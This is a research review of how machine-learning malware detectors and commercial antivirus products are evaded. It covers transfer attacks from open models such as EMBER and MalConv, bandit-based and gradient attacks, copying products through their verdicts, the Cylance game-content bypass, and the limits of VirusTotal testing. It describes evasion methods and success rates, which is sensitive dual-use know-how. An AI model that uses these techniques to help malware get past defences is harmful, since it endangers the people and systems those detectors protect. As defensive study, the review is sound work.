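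Other tests did not measure how much random changes alone would reduce detection. In *URET* (2023), the average detection rate for 38 files fell from 82% to 58% after they were altered, and one engine detected only 6% of the altered files. *Practical Attacks on Machine Learning* (2022) describes a single altered copy of the Petya ransomware, which 40 engines detected, compared with 59 for the original. Petya is so well known that many engines probably have signatures or hashes for it, so adding random data might also have reduced detection.

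### Why the figures can't be compared directly

Anderson and colleagues report the median number of engines that detect a file, Demetrio and colleagues report the average number, and Kozák and colleagues average the evasion rates of eight chosen engines. A fall from 46.6 engines to 34.5 is a net loss of 26% of detections, which is different from an evasion rate of 26% because an evasion rate doesn't count new detections. If an engine misses ten files that it used to detect and flags ten that it used to miss, its detection rate stays the same but its evasion rate is above zero.

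The choice of engines also matters. An average over 70 engines includes minor products that may be easy to evade, whereas the eight in the AMG test all did well in an independent comparison. But this can't explain the whole difference between the studies. The nine products that Demetrio and colleagues tested also included many leading ones, and together they lost 36% of their detections after the attack, while AMG's agent had an evasion rate of 2.31%.

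The amount of change is a more likely reason. Demetrio and colleagues' attack roughly doubled or tripled the size of the original files, which averaged 343 kilobytes, while AMG's agent enlarged files by 3.57%. The two sets of random changes had more similar effects, with a loss of 14% of detections across the nine products and an average evasion rate of 11.65% across AMG's eight. Those figures come from different files, engines and years, so their similarity may be a coincidence. But they suggest that leading engines lose about a tenth of their detections to changes made without knowledge of any model.

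### Products that did worse than open models

In most of these tests, open models are easy to evade and leading engines are fairly resistant. Fleshman, Raff and colleagues (2018), in *Static Malware Detection & Subterfuge*, found the reverse. They compared four commercial antivirus products with two open-style models that they had trained on about 2 million files, MalConv and an n-gram model, which looks for particular short sequences of bytes. They applied up to ten random changes to each of 1,000 malicious files, scanning after every change and stopping once the detector missed the file. Separately, they packed a much larger test set.

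| Detector | Malware detected | Harmless files flagged | Files that evaded after random changes | Packed malware detected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| N-gram model | 98.7% | 7.9% | 3 | 95.0% |
| MalConv | 97.2% | 9.3% | 20 | 92.2% |
| AV1 | 99.5% | 5.7% | 783 | 60.8% |
| AV2 | 64.9% | 0.6% | not stated | 56.5% |
| AV3 | 80.5% | 1.5% | 130 | 57.6% |
| AV4 | 91.9% | 6.6% | 215 | 95.2% |

The open models' features explain much of the conflict between these results. Random changes mostly affect headers and section names or add a little content, and EMBER's trees read many of those values directly. Fleshman and colleagues chose models that read raw bytes because they expected models with hand-made features to be easier to evade. The random changes moved both models' scores by less than 1% on average. Yet in the 2018 experiment on training data, bytes chosen with MalConv's own gradient got up to 71%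 of files past one copy of the model. MalConv can therefore be almost unaffected by random changes and still be easy to evade when the attacker chooses the changes for it. Fleshman and colleagues found that two models resisted random changes, a narrower result than their phrase "more robust" suggests.

The open models also benefited from loose thresholds. If a detector's threshold is low enough to flag 8% or 9% of harmless files, a malicious file's score can fall further before the detector misses it. No vendor could sell such a detector. But the thresholds were probably a smaller factor here, since the scores moved so little. They matter more for the packing test, where the n-gram model flagged 25% of harmless files after packing and MalConv flagged 32%. Both models kept detecting packed malware partly because packing itself made them more likely to flag a file.

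The test was also harder on the products than a VirusTotal scan would have been. Fleshman and colleagues installed the products on their own machines because licence terms kept them from using VirusTotal. They turned off cloud features that might have uploaded their files and left out products that advertised machine learning as their main technology. Each product had to detect up to ten successive versions of a file, and a single miss counted as an evasion. In the AMG test, by contrast, the tool chose its changes without querying the engines. The malware had also been in circulation for some time, so the products could have detected many originals by a hash or signature that no longer matched after the first change.

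A different kind of alteration reversed the ranking again. Fleshman and colleagues inserted malicious code into 13,560 harmless programs by a method that reuses instructions already present in each program. The share flagged by the open models barely changed, rising from 14.9% to 15.3% for the n-gram model and from 17.6% to 18.8% for MalConv. Three of the products changed about as little, but AV4 flagged an additional 22% of the programs. The researchers suspect that AV4's vendor had written a defence against this method. They also showed that an n-gram model trained on examples of the method could recognise it 97.6% of the time. The ranking therefore depends on whether each detector's makers have seen the alteration before, and a vendor can add a rule for a new one without waiting for enough examples to retrain a model.

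### What a VirusTotal scan measures

An engine on VirusTotal may not behave like the product that customers install. Košťál and Jureček point out that vendors may use different settings there and leave out cloud analysis that runs the file. Anderson and colleagues warn that the service doesn't represent a vendor's full detection platform, and Kaspersky is among the vendors that have objected to such tests. These differences could bias a test in either direction, because a vendor might choose a lower threshold for a scanning service, where a false alarm doesn't delete anyone's files, or might leave out the components that would have caught the altered file.

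The missing behavioural layer matters especially for this kind of test because a functionality-preserving change doesn't alter what the program does. Demetrio and colleagues acknowledge that their attack doesn't work against systems that run the file and judge its behaviour. A behavioural rule that would have stopped the original should also stop the altered copy. An engine's miss therefore shows that the file got past one layer of the product, but a customer with the full product might still be safe.

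A detection is just as hard to interpret. VirusTotal reports a verdict and usually a name for the malware, but a tester generally can't tell whether a signature, a fuzzy hash or a classifier produced the verdict. An engine can flag an altered file because a signature matches an unchanged part of it, even if the changes fooled the engine's classifier. The low evasion rates in the AMG test are therefore good evidence that files altered against an open model seldom evade commercial products, but much weaker evidence that the products' classifiers differ from EMBER.

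Counting engines also overstates how much evidence there is. Some vendors license another company's engine, and others belong to the same company or share data. If one widely licensed engine misses an altered file, several products on VirusTotal may miss it too. A drop of 12 detections could therefore represent far fewer than 12 independent failures. None of the transfer tests corrects for this, although Joyce and colleagues do so when they label files for EMBER2024, by counting only unrelated engines.

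The originals in these tests are also usually old, so vendors have had months or years to write signatures for them, while the altered copies are new on the day of the scan. Košťál and Jureček's software reused a VirusTotal report if it found a recent enough one and otherwise uploaded the file, so the verdicts on an original and its altered copy can also come from different dates. Part of any fall in detections may therefore occur because the altered file is new. Comparing the altered copies with randomly changed ones corrects for this, provided the tester scans both sets at the same time.

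Testers could rescan the altered files weeks later to see whether the engines still miss them, but the first upload may affect the later result. Security companies exchange files under sharing agreements, and users with access to VirusTotal's programming interface can download submitted files. If more engines detect an altered file a month later, the vendors may have added its hash to a list or improved their classifiers. To tell which, a tester would have to hold back some altered files from the first scan and submit them only at the second.

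Shared verdicts can also spread the effects of an attack to later models. Košťál and Jureček simulated a developer who adds altered files to the training data and labels them with another classifier's verdicts. When all the added files had fooled that classifier and were therefore labelled harmless, the evasion rate on the family-labelled files rose from 26.1% to 92.8%, even though the added files made up only 0.5% of the training data. Accuracy on ordinary files barely changed, so the developer might not notice. When at most a tenth of the added files had the wrong label, training on them generally reduced evasion. A vendor that takes labels from other companies' engines might therefore benefit from training on altered files if few of them fool those engines, but be harmed if many do.

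### Malware that every engine missed at first

Transfer tests select files that an open model misses and try them on commercial engines. EMBER2024 allows the reverse test. Its challenge set contains the 6,315 malicious files that every engine on VirusTotal missed at first and that enough engines flagged on a later rescan. Nobody altered these files to fool the benchmark model or used the model to select them.

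Joyce and colleagues combined these files with the 303,000 harmless files in the ordinary test set. The benchmark model's AUC fell from 0.9969 on the ordinary test set to 0.9542, which means the chance that a random malicious file scores below a random harmless one rose from 0.3% to 4.6%. Among the models they trained on one format each, AUC fell less for programs built on Microsoft's .NET platform (from 0.9980 to 0.9865) than for PDF documents (from 0.9912 to 0.9066).

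The precision-recall score, which summarises how many of a model's alarms are correct as it detects a growing share of the malware, fell from 0.9971 to 0.5722. But like the F1 score, it depends on the share of malware in the test set, which is half in the ordinary set and only 2% in the challenge set. Suppose a model detects every malicious file in both sets and flags 1% of the harmless files, which is 3,030 false alarms. Then 99% of its alarms are correct on the ordinary set but only 68% on the challenge set, even though it detects malware and clears harmless files at the same rates in both.

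Another test by Joyce and colleagues shows that rarity isn't the whole reason. They combined the same harmless files with 2,709 malicious ones from families absent from the training data. Malware was even rarer, at 0.9%, but the precision-recall figure was 0.8992. The files that every engine had missed were therefore harder for the open model to detect than malware from ordinary new families. Newness alone doesn't explain the difference, since Joyce and colleagues drew the missed files from all 64 weeks of collection, and the training data covers most of those weeks.

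This is evidence that some of the same malware is hard for both open and commercial detectors to identify. The overlap may come partly from the open model's training labels, which were based on verdicts from the engines that had missed these files. It is also far from complete. With a ROC AUC of 0.9542, the model still scored most of the files higher than most harmless ones, so at a loose enough threshold it would have caught many that every engine first missed. Joyce and colleagues don't report how many it would have caught at a 1% false-positive rate. The set also excludes malware that the engines still missed on the rescan, because those files never received a malicious label.

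## Attacks run directly against commercial products

An attacker targeting a particular product can test files against it directly instead of preparing them on an open model and hoping they transfer. Anyone can install a consumer antivirus program, scan a file, change it and scan it again. Researchers who do this are testing attack transfer, using the product's own verdicts to guide a method that may come from work on open models.

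### One attack, two open models and three products

*MAB-Malware*, which Kozák and colleagues used for comparison in their transfer test, is one such attack. Wei Song and colleagues at the University of California, Riverside, and the antivirus company Avast designed it to need only a yes-or-no verdict from the target. It treats the choice of changes as a multi-armed bandit problem, in which a gambler chooses among slot machines with unknown odds. Each "machine" is one kind of change together with the content it uses. The tool estimates how often each machine succeeds, mostly picks those with good records, and occasionally tries one with little data. When a file evades the target, the tool removes any unnecessary changes and credits only the remaining ones with the success.

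Song and colleagues started with 5,000 malicious files that over 80% of VirusTotal's engines flagged and that behaved maliciously in a sandbox. Their attack, which received only verdicts from the classifiers, had an evasion rate of 74.4% against EMBER and 97.72% against MalConv. Demetrio and colleagues' attack, which adds sections of harmless content, had rates of 50.0% against EMBER and 63.6% against MalConv under the same restriction.

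They then ran the attack on three leading antivirus products, which they don't name. They used the free versions with default settings and tested only 1,000 files because the products scan slowly. Depending on the product, 32% to 48% of the files evaded detection, a smaller share than with either open model.

Much of this success had little to do with what the tool learned. Song and colleagues compared the trained attack with one that picked changes at random from the same set. On two products, the trained attack did only 8% to 9% better. On the third, it was ahead early on but finished about level. Against the open models, the trained attack did much better than random choice. Someone who had tested only EMBER and MalConv would have correctly guessed that the attack works on products, but would have overestimated how much the learning contributes.

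Fewer than 7% of the files that evaded an open model also evaded a product, and the same was true in reverse. Out of 1,000 malicious files that EMBER detects, the attack gets about 744 past it, but at a transfer rate of 7%, only about 52 of those would also get past a given product. When the same attack is run directly against the product, it gets 320 to 480 files out of 1,000 past it.

Sources disagree about how often the files transfer between the two open models. The preprint of *MAB-Malware* puts the rate above 80%, while a summary of the work in *Statically Detecting Adversarial Malware* (2021) gives 23% from EMBER to MalConv and 10% in the other direction. Kozák and colleagues measured 60.1% from EMBER to MalConv in their own test. All three sources report that few files transfer to commercial products.

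### Different weaknesses behind the same success

Because the tool strips out unnecessary changes, the ones that remain indicate what each detector was reacting to. Most evasions of EMBER and MalConv involved adding a lot of content, and changes of a few bytes had almost no effect. Tiny changes were often enough to evade the commercial products. Changing a single byte got 33 files past one product, 32 past another and 3 past the third.

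If a product changes its verdict after a one-byte edit, it most likely detected the original by a hash or an exact signature. Other small edits worked because the products relied on superficial properties, such as the number or names of a file's sections. In these cases the attack transferred to the products but exploited different weaknesses there. A program that tries one change after another will find whatever weakness its target has, so its success against both EMBER and a product doesn't show that the two share a flaw.

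Song and colleagues infer that one product relied mainly on signatures, because adding a lot of content hardly affected it. The other two responded to added content, which suggests that they use machine learning and may share some of the open models' weakness. This is a reasonable guess, but no vendor confirmed it.

They also suggest why professional products might rely on such fragile features. Simple rules are fast and cause few false alarms. Vendors also have to stop the malware circulating now, which may not use the techniques researchers study. A vendor may tolerate a miss by the file scanner if another part of the product stops the program once it runs.

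To test that last possibility, Song and colleagues altered 30 ransomware files to evade the scanners and then ran them. Two of the products blocked them. The third detected all 30 when it had an internet connection, but without one it let them all encrypt the test machine's files. The main tests had used a simulated network, which cut the products off from their cloud services. The 32% to 48% therefore probably overstates the danger to a customer who is online. However, the sample was small and contained only ransomware, whose behaviour is unusually conspicuous.

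In *How to train your antivirus*, Cortellazzi, Tsingenopoulos and colleagues (2024) studied a type of model that a well-known antivirus company uses on reports of what programs do when they run. They describe this behavioural detection as vulnerable to evasion and spurious correlations, both of which researchers also find in models that read files. They aimed to harden the model by training it on altered programs.

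### A stronger attack narrows the gap

*MalwareTotal*, by He, Fu and colleagues, reports much higher success against commercial products. They designed their attack for detectors that combine several methods, and it accounts for the order of its changes. Song and colleagues had deliberately ignored order because they considered most changes independent of one another.

| Target | MAB-Malware | MalwareTotal |
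|---|---|---|
| EMBER | 74.4% | 98.67% |
| MalConv | 97.72% | 100% |
| Antivirus software | 32% to 48% (three unnamed products) | ClamAV 95.33%, Avast 92.63%, ESET 98.52% |

With MAB-Malware, evasion rates were at least 26 percentage points lower against the products than against EMBER. With MalwareTotal, the largest gap was 6 points, and the rate against ESET was about the same as against EMBER. The two studies used different files and mostly or entirely different products, so their results aren't directly comparable. Still, they show that a fixed correction can't convert an open model's evasion rate into a product's. The gap depends heavily on whether the attack was built for open models or for products.

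The products in the table also aren't all commercial classifiers. ClamAV is free, open-source software that relies largely on signatures, so a 95.33% evasion rate against it shows mainly that the attack can break up byte patterns. Avast and ESET combine several detection methods, and the figures don't show which methods failed.

In tests by He and colleagues, training on earlier, known attacks didn't effectively stop MalwareTotal. Retraining a model on files altered by MalwareTotal raised its accuracy on such files by 88.51 percentage points. A vendor's product trained on published attacks could therefore do very well in a test that uses one of them and badly against a new one. An open model that nobody has updated since its release lacks this advantage, which may partly explain why products look stronger against familiar attacks.

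### Copying a product by asking it questions

Running an attack on a product is slow, and an online product may report the attempts to its vendor. An attacker can instead scan a few thousand ordinary files with the product, train a model to copy its verdicts, and attack that model in private. *Stealing and Evading Malware Classifiers and Antivirus at Low False Positive Conditions* (Rigaki and Garcia, 2022) tested this on three open models and four antivirus products.

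They measured each copy by its agreement with the target, the share of test files on which the two give the same verdict:

agreement = (test files on which copy and target agree) / (all test files)

Rigaki and Garcia trained the copy in rounds. They started with a first batch of the target's verdicts, then used the copy to score files the target hadn't yet seen. They sent the target the files with the least certain scores, since those verdicts should be the most informative about the target's decision boundary. For the open models (EMBER's 2018 trees, and the trees and neural network that came with SOREL-20M), they allowed 25,000 queries. The best copies agreed with their targets on 97.8% to 99.1% of test files.

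The four products were all top performers in tests of home antivirus software, and their vendors said publicly that they used machine learning. Rigaki and Garcia installed them on machines without an internet connection and allowed 4,000 queries for each. The best copies reached 97.37% agreement with AV1, 99.00% with AV2, 98.58% with AV3 and 96.93% with AV4. (These labels have no connection with the anonymous products in other studies.)

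Such agreement hardly measures whether a copy shares the product's mistakes, which is what an attacker needs, because the products made so few mistakes on ordinary files. AV2's verdict was correct for 99.94% of the test files, so a perfectly accurate detector built without any knowledge of AV2 would have agreed with it 99.94% of the time, more often than the copy did. Such a detector would also have agreed more often than the copy with AV1 (98.20% compared with 97.37%) and AV3 (99.47% compared with 98.58%), and about as often with AV4.

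### What the public data contributed

The most successful copies were trained on EMBER as well as on the products' verdicts. Rigaki and Garcia gave EMBER's features and labels 20% of the total weight in training and the product's verdicts 80%. For comparison, they trained a neural network of the same design without EMBER. The table shows the best agreement each version reached with up to 4,000 queries.

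| Product | Without EMBER | With EMBER |
|---|---|---|
| AV1 | 78.55% | 97.37% |
| AV2 | 82.38% | 99.00% |
| AV3 | 82.79% | 98.58% |
| AV4 | 78.82% | 96.93% |

Adding the public EMBER dataset to the network's training data raised its agreement with the commercial products by 16 to 19 points. Without EMBER, agreement stayed below 84% for every product, even when the researchers queried it for verdicts on about 140,000 files. The choice of files to send mattered little when EMBER was included, as files picked at random gave 95% to 98% agreement.

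Much of a commercial product's behavior on ordinary files is therefore predictable from a public dataset. This is consistent with EMBER's use of antivirus verdicts as labels, but it is weak evidence of how the product would handle altered files.

When Rigaki and Garcia copied the two SOREL-20M models using only files from EMBER, which covers a similar period but has little overlap with SOREL-20M, the best agreement fell from about 99% to about 96%. The SOREL-20M models also made more errors on the unfamiliar files. With the threshold raised to 0.9, the trees still flagged about 8% of EMBER's harmless files and the neural network about 11%, compared with 0.2% and 0.6% on SOREL-20M's own files at a threshold of 0.5. An outsider who queries a product with files unlike those of its customers may be copying how it behaves on files that matter little to the vendor.

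### Evading the copy and evading the product

Rigaki and Garcia then used the copies to prepare altered malware. They ran MAB-Malware on 1,000 files and Demetrio and colleagues' attack, GAMMA, on 200, repeating both with different random choices. The table shows how many files each product detected when the attacks targeted the copy trained with EMBER. The first figure is for the product offline, and the second is for the product after it connected to the internet and updated.

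| Product | MAB-Malware originals | After MAB-Malware | After GAMMA |
|---|---|---|---|
| AV1 | 89.0% / 88.9% | 79.5% / 80.6% | 56.2% / 58.2% |
| AV2 | 100% / 100% | 100% / 99.97% | 98.8% / 97.8% |
| AV3 | 77.1% / 99.3% | 68.4% / 95.6% | 47.7% / 82.1% |
| AV4 | 82.5% / 99.9% | 78.9% / 94.2% | 76.6% / 99.9% |

AV2 was almost immune, even though its copy had the highest agreement with the original product. GAMMA reduced the detection rates of AV1 and AV3 by about 30 percentage points when they were offline. Rigaki and Garcia report this as an evasion rate of over 40%, but that includes files the products had missed before anyone altered them. Excluding those files, each product had a net loss of a little under 40% of its original detections.

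Attacking a product directly worked better than attacking a copy of it, but took far longer. GAMMA needs about 210 scans per file, or 42,000 for 200 files, whereas copying a product took at most 4,000 scans in total. Rigaki and Garcia stopped running MAB-Malware directly against AV4 after 24 hours and counted only the files that had evaded AV4 by then.

Rigaki and Garcia also prepared files on the three open models, without using any knowledge of the products. These files evaded the products about as often as files prepared on the copies. Against AV1 and AV4, GAMMA did slightly better with EMBER's own model than with the copies. Although the copies agreed with the products on 97% to 99% of ordinary files, they were no more useful for evading the products than models anyone could download.

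Rigaki and Garcia nevertheless recommend copies over open models, because a frozen model will become outdated as malware changes. They didn't measure this, though it may be right in the long run. One likely reason for the tie is that the copies used EMBER's features. A product may base its verdict on a signature or on what the file does in an emulator, and a copy trained without this information can only predict the verdict from features that correlate with it. An attack that changes those features can then lower the copy's score without changing the product's verdict.

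It is also possible that any large addition of harmless content would have worked, and that the choice of model hardly mattered. The study did not test randomly chosen changes as a control, and the four copies of each product gave nearly identical results. With GAMMA, for example, AV1 detected between 55.6% and 57.5% of the files offline, whichever copy was used to make them. Rigaki and Garcia suspect that AV1 and AV3 are generally more susceptible to an attack that adds sections. If so, these products share a broad weakness with the open models, and an attacker does not need a careful copy of the product to exploit it.

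MAB-Malware removes unnecessary changes from the files it alters, which also reduced transfer. Rigaki and Garcia found that the products missed more of the altered files before this trimming than after it. This fits the gradient account, since a trimmed file only just evades the surrogate. The low transfer rate in Song and colleagues' study may partly have the same cause.

Results for the two SOREL-20M models also suggest that high agreement between a copy and its target does not guarantee that attacks will transfer. The two models use the same features and training files, and good copies of each agreed with their target about 99% of the time. Yet files that MAB-Malware prepared using the copies seldom evaded the neural network, and evaded the tree-based model more often.

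Connecting to the internet helped AV3 and AV4 a great deal. AV4 went from detecting about three-quarters of GAMMA's files to practically all of them. Part of the gain came from updates and part from cloud analysis, and the test can't separate the two. AV1 barely improved. An offline test would therefore have exaggerated the weakness of AV3 and AV4 but described AV1 quite accurately.

### The Cylance dispute

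In July 2019, the security company Skylight Cyber published *Cylance, I Kill You!*, about an antivirus product that relied on a neural network. Skylight's researchers studied the installed product and found that its model gave far too much weight to content from one video game. When they added some of that content to a malicious file, without changing the malware itself, the product usually classified the file as harmless. Skylight reported that this worked for all of the ten most common malware programs of May 2019 and for close to 90% of a larger sample of 384 files.

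Cylance accepted that there was a flaw but denied that the bypass was universal. CERT Coordination Center's *Cylance Antivirus Products Susceptible to Concatenation Bypass* (2019) gives a success rate of about 85% from outside reports and 50% from Cylance's internal testing. With a few hundred files, chance can't explain a gap that wide, so the two sides probably used different files or tested different parts of the product. Cylance's objection to the word "universal" was fair, since a method that fails on half of all files isn't universal. But the same added content worked on many unrelated programs, without the separate search for each file that MAB-Malware needs. CERT judged that an attacker would need little effort at either success rate.

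Cylance sent customers an automatic update on 21 July, three days after Skylight's public disclosure. The update changed the parser to detect manipulated features and keep them from affecting the score, strengthened the model to detect when certain features carried disproportionate weight, and removed the features that were easiest to tamper with. Gimenez and colleagues later got good results on EMBER with a version of that last step.

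Cylance told the CERT Coordination Center that the update "fully remediated" the vulnerability. CERT expected the update to stop the particular content that Skylight had used and to make similar tricks harder to find, but it considered the flaw an instance of a broader weakness in machine learning, with no easy solution. It thought the remaining features "almost certainly" left enough room for tampering. It also thought Skylight's method of finding the product's features would probably work on other security products that use machine learning.

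CERT based this judgement largely on attacks that had fooled similar neural networks in face recognition and self-driving cars. It wrote that it knew of no public evidence on whether the structure of files makes such attacks harder. But two studies from 2018 offered closer evidence. Anderson and colleagues had evaded a Windows malware model by modifying working files, and Suciu and colleagues had done the same to several copies of MalConv.

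Open research had also identified this kind of weakness. Incer and colleagues had designed their monotonic classifier in 2018 to prevent added content from lowering a file's score, so anyone who had read their paper would have known to ask whether Cylance's model had the same problem.

The published success rates would have understated the risk to a commercial model with plenty of training data, though. In Suciu and colleagues' experiment, content from harmless files got at most 2% of malware past the copies of MalConv with large training sets. In Cylance's own tests, Skylight's attack got 50% past the product. The rates differ because Suciu and colleagues copied whatever came at the start of a harmless file, while Skylight had studied the product and knew which content it weighted too heavily.

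Nobody could have identified that content by studying an open model. According to *MAB-Malware*, Cylance had whitelisted certain families of programs, including an online game, to reduce false alarms. CERT likewise mentions unusual design choices that gave the model a whitelisting function. The weakness therefore came from a correction that one vendor made for its own customers, and EMBER's benchmark has no equivalent. An outsider could still have predicted that a vendor under pressure to avoid false alarms would make exceptions, and that those exceptions would be a good place to look for weaknesses.

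### Products that reveal their scores or rules

Sometimes a product reveals enough that an attacker doesn't need public data. Proofpoint's email filter used to include its scores in message headers. The vulnerability record CVE-2019-20634 describes how an attacker could collect these scores, train a copy of the classifier on them, and use the copy to write malicious emails that score better.

Attackers could learn even more about Google's phishing filter, because Chrome ran the classifier on the user's computer. In *Cracking Classifiers for Evasion*, Liang and colleagues (2016) worked out 84.8% of its scoring rules from the copy in the browser. They then altered 100 real phishing pages, all of which evaded the filter. Unlike the antivirus studies, this one tested the classifier alone, so the result can't be due to a hash list or a signature. The study didn't test Google's other defences against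 phishing, which the researchers didn't have on their machine.

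## What vendors and academics have argued

Vendors know things about their products that outside tests can't reveal, but they want to sell those products. Academics usually don't have that motive, but many have built their work on open datasets and would like the results to matter. Statements from either group are weaker evidence than measurements, and they deserve the most weight when they go against the speaker's interest or when someone else has tested them.

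### The benchmark and the product

Endgame made the vendors' basic argument when it released EMBER, calling the benchmark model "a research model and not a production model" and advising against using it as antivirus software. Endgame had not optimised the model and did not constantly update it with new data, and it said the model performed worse than most production systems.

Endgame was in a good position to compare the two because Phil Roth, one of EMBER's two creators, also worked on the company's own classifier, MalwareScore. Roth's *Engineering Lessons Learned by Data Scientists in Growing MalwareScore* describes how the classifier grew from competition code written in 2015 into a model that ran on customers' workstations. But Endgame compared only how well the models detect malware. It gave no figures for the products and made no claim about how either kind of model responds to altered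 files.

In the same announcement, Endgame recommended EMBER as a "good target" for research on getting past antivirus engines. This advice makes sense if the aim is to develop attack methods, since a method can work on a product even when the individual files that evade EMBER don't. Endgame also used EMBER to plan MalwareScore's retraining, so it evidently thought some results carried over.

An academic could reply that tuning and updates make a model more accurate without removing its weaknesses, but the experiments support this only in part. Endgame suggested feature selection as one of several easy improvements, and Gimenez and colleagues made a random forest much harder to evade, with little loss of accuracy, by dropping EMBER's fragile features. A vendor that made Endgame's improvements might end up with a model that is much harder to evade or only more accurate, depending on which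 features it kept.

Roth has since moved to CrowdStrike, and Hyrum Anderson, EMBER's other creator, to Cisco. Both worked on EMBER2024 with researchers from the consultancy Booz Allen Hamilton and the Laboratory for Physical Sciences. In its EMBER2024 announcement, CrowdStrike says the original EMBER was too easy to classify, and too small to reflect the difficulty of training and shipping a commercial product. It also says EMBER helped significantly advance detection in security products, including its Falcon platform, and the two statements can both be true. If ideas that did well on EMBER also improved Falcon, at least some rankings must have transferred, but CrowdStrike gives no example that an outsider could check.

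To remedy the easy benchmark, Joyce and colleagues propose testing classifiers on the files that every engine missed at first. They argue that these difficult files let researchers quickly estimate classifiers' relative performance with a small dataset. They don't test whether a classifier that does well on these files also does well on a vendor's data or against deliberate alterations.

### What production scale adds

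Sophos AI presented SOREL-20M as the first "production-scale" malware dataset open to the public. Its size helps most with measurement. If a vendor accepts one false alarm per 100,000 harmless files, a single file would set the threshold on EMBER's test set, which has 100,000 harmless files. SOREL-20M's test set has 2,834,441, so about 28 would lie above the threshold. A count of one is too small to be useful, but chance typically moves a count of 28 by about five in either direction, which is tolerable.

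A large test set also makes comparisons between models more stable. Harang and Rudd advise training each model several times from different random starting points, because variation between runs can otherwise be mistaken for a difference between designs. With both precautions, a researcher can be fairly confident about which model detects more of SOREL-20M's malware.

"Production-scale" is generous, though, because the recommended training set has 12.7 million files, at the lower end of the tens to hundreds of millions that Harang and Rudd give for commercial models. They also report that performance kept improving with larger datasets in Sophos's internal work.

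SOREL-20M leaves out the harmless program files because other companies own the rights to them. A researcher who invents a new feature can compute it only for the 9.9 million malicious files, so they can't use SOREL-20M alone to train a detector on that feature or measure the detector's false-positive rate. This rules out much of the research on robust features, even though the choice of features can matter more for robustness than the amount of data. Sophos also disabled the malware, so a tester running attack experiments must repair each file before checking that an altered version still works.

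ReversingLabs, Sophos's partner on SOREL-20M, wrote that researchers and security teams will always need more data representative of the systems they protect. This is a fair point, because results from twenty million files supplied by two companies are precise for those files but may not hold for others. Vieira and colleagues found that models trained on other open data missed most of SOREL-20M's malware.

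### VirusTotal's objection, and a test of it

Many academic claims about products depend on VirusTotal, which has long objected to this use of its service. VirusTotal (2007) complained about a press report that claimed one product was superior because it alone had detected a certain file. The company's current help page, *Why don't you have statistics comparing antivirus performance?*, gives three reasons against such comparisons:

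- The engines are command-line versions, which may lack a desktop product's behavioural analysis and firewall.
- Some engines are designed for network gateways, where false alarms are less visible, so they can be more aggressive than desktop products.
- Some vendors choose different settings for VirusTotal than for their customers.

VirusTotal's *Maintaining a healthy community* (2016) told users not to generate comparative metrics between antivirus products. Its *Terms of Service* (2021) also prohibited using the service for antivirus testing or to "prove or disprove a concept", and required a vendor's permission before anyone publicly attributed a result to that vendor. These restrictions may be one reason transfer studies often leave the engines unnamed.

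Vendors usually take the objection to mean that VirusTotal makes their products look weaker than they are. WeLiveSecurity (2008), the blog of the antivirus company ESET, argued that command-line scanning puts products with sophisticated behavioural analysis at a disadvantage. But the difference in settings can also make products look stronger. Another VirusTotal help page says that vendors often give their engines stronger heuristics there, or signatures still in testing. Abrams's *VirusTotal tips, tricks and myths* (2017) calls it a myth that a detection on VirusTotal means the scanner really detects the malware.

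In *Measuring and Modeling the Label Dynamics of Online Anti-Malware Engines*, Zhu, Shi and colleagues compared the desktop products of 36 vendors with the same vendors' engines on VirusTotal. They used two commercial tools to disguise the code of four known ransomware programs, ran each of the 120 resulting files to confirm that it still worked, and scanned the files with both versions.

Every vendor's VirusTotal and desktop versions disagreed on some of the malware. On average, they disagreed on 25.4% of the files disguised with one tool and 29.2% of those disguised with the other. For three vendors, the figure was over 90% with the first tool, because their VirusTotal engines detected most of the files and their desktop products detected none. Of the 36 vendors, 25 detected a larger share of malware on VirusTotal than on the desktop, while 26 had higher precision on the desktop.

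Zhu and colleagues ran the main test without an internet connection. When they reconnected the desktop products, 13 gave different results and the gap between the desktop and VirusTotal versions narrowed, but the VirusTotal versions still tended to catch more.

VirusTotal is therefore right that its engines differ from the products, but when scanning files, the products mostly detect less than the engines, contrary to what vendors imply. A customer's scanner may miss an altered file that an engine on VirusTotal catches, so the low evasion rates in some transfer tests could understate how often such files evade desktop scanners. However, Zhu and colleagues tested only ransomware and scanned the files without running them, so the vendors' point about behavioural analysis still stands.

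The same study found that many changes in an engine's verdict are temporary, which adds noise to transfer tests. Zhu and colleagues rescanned 14,423 ordinary files every day for over a year with 65 engines, and more than half of all verdict changes reversed the next day. Of the 115 academic papers they surveyed, 104 relied on a single scan of each file. A tester who scans an original once and its altered copy once could therefore count a temporary change as an evasion. Zhu and colleagues recommend scanning on three consecutive days, which removes most of this problem with little extra work.

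### Kaspersky attacks a model like its own

In *How to confuse antimalware neural networks* (2021), Kaspersky objected to Demetrio and colleagues' work, arguing that an average over VirusTotal's engines doesn't show how an attack performs against leading products. It added that most products still use traditional detection methods, so a lost detection doesn't show that the attack fooled a machine learning model.

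The first point is only partly fair, because Demetrio and colleagues' 2020 preprint gave separate results for nine well-known products. The second point is correct and applies to nearly every VirusTotal test. Kaspersky avoided this problem by attacking a classifier alone.

Researchers at a security vendor built a neural network "similar to our product model" and trained it on about 300 million files, half of them malicious. They set the threshold to flag one in 100,000 harmless files. At that threshold, the network detected about 60% of malware. The features came from a file's headers, sections and text strings. The strings were stored in a Bloom filter, a long row of bits that all start at 0. Several hash functions each assign a string to a position in the row, and the bits at those positions become 1, so adding a string to a file can turn bits on but never off.

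Kaspersky distinguished three levels of access. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the whole model, for example after extracting it from software on a customer's computer, as Skylight did with Cylance's. In a grey-box attack, the model runs on the vendor's servers, but the customer's software computes the features, so the attacker can study the feature pipeline and scan files to get verdicts. In a black-box attack, the vendor also computes the features. Kaspersky considered this the hardest case for the attacker and tested only the other two. It called the grey-box arrangement typical of the industry, because features are much smaller than files and raise fewer legal problems when they leave the customer's machine.

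The attack only added new sections and strings. At each step, it computed the gradient of the network's score, moved the numerical features in the direction that lowered the score, and corrected any value that a real section couldn't have. It also turned on the one Bloom filter bit that would lower the score most. The table shows how much of the previously detected malware evaded the network after the attack.

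| Attack | Share that evaded the network |
|---|---|
| White-box, sections and strings | about 89% |
| White-box, strings only | 80% |
| White-box, sections only | about 73% |
| One average section, added to every file | 17% |
| Several average sections, one for each group of similar attacks | 25% to 30% |

The classifier had been trained on hundreds of millions of files, yet an evasion rate of 89% reduced its detections from 60 of every 100 malicious files to fewer than seven.

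The two rows with average sections show the results of Kaspersky's test for a universal weakness like the one in Cylance's product. Kaspersky concluded that the network had no such weakness, but it built these sections by averaging the results of attacks on individual files. A direct search for one section that works on many files might have done better.

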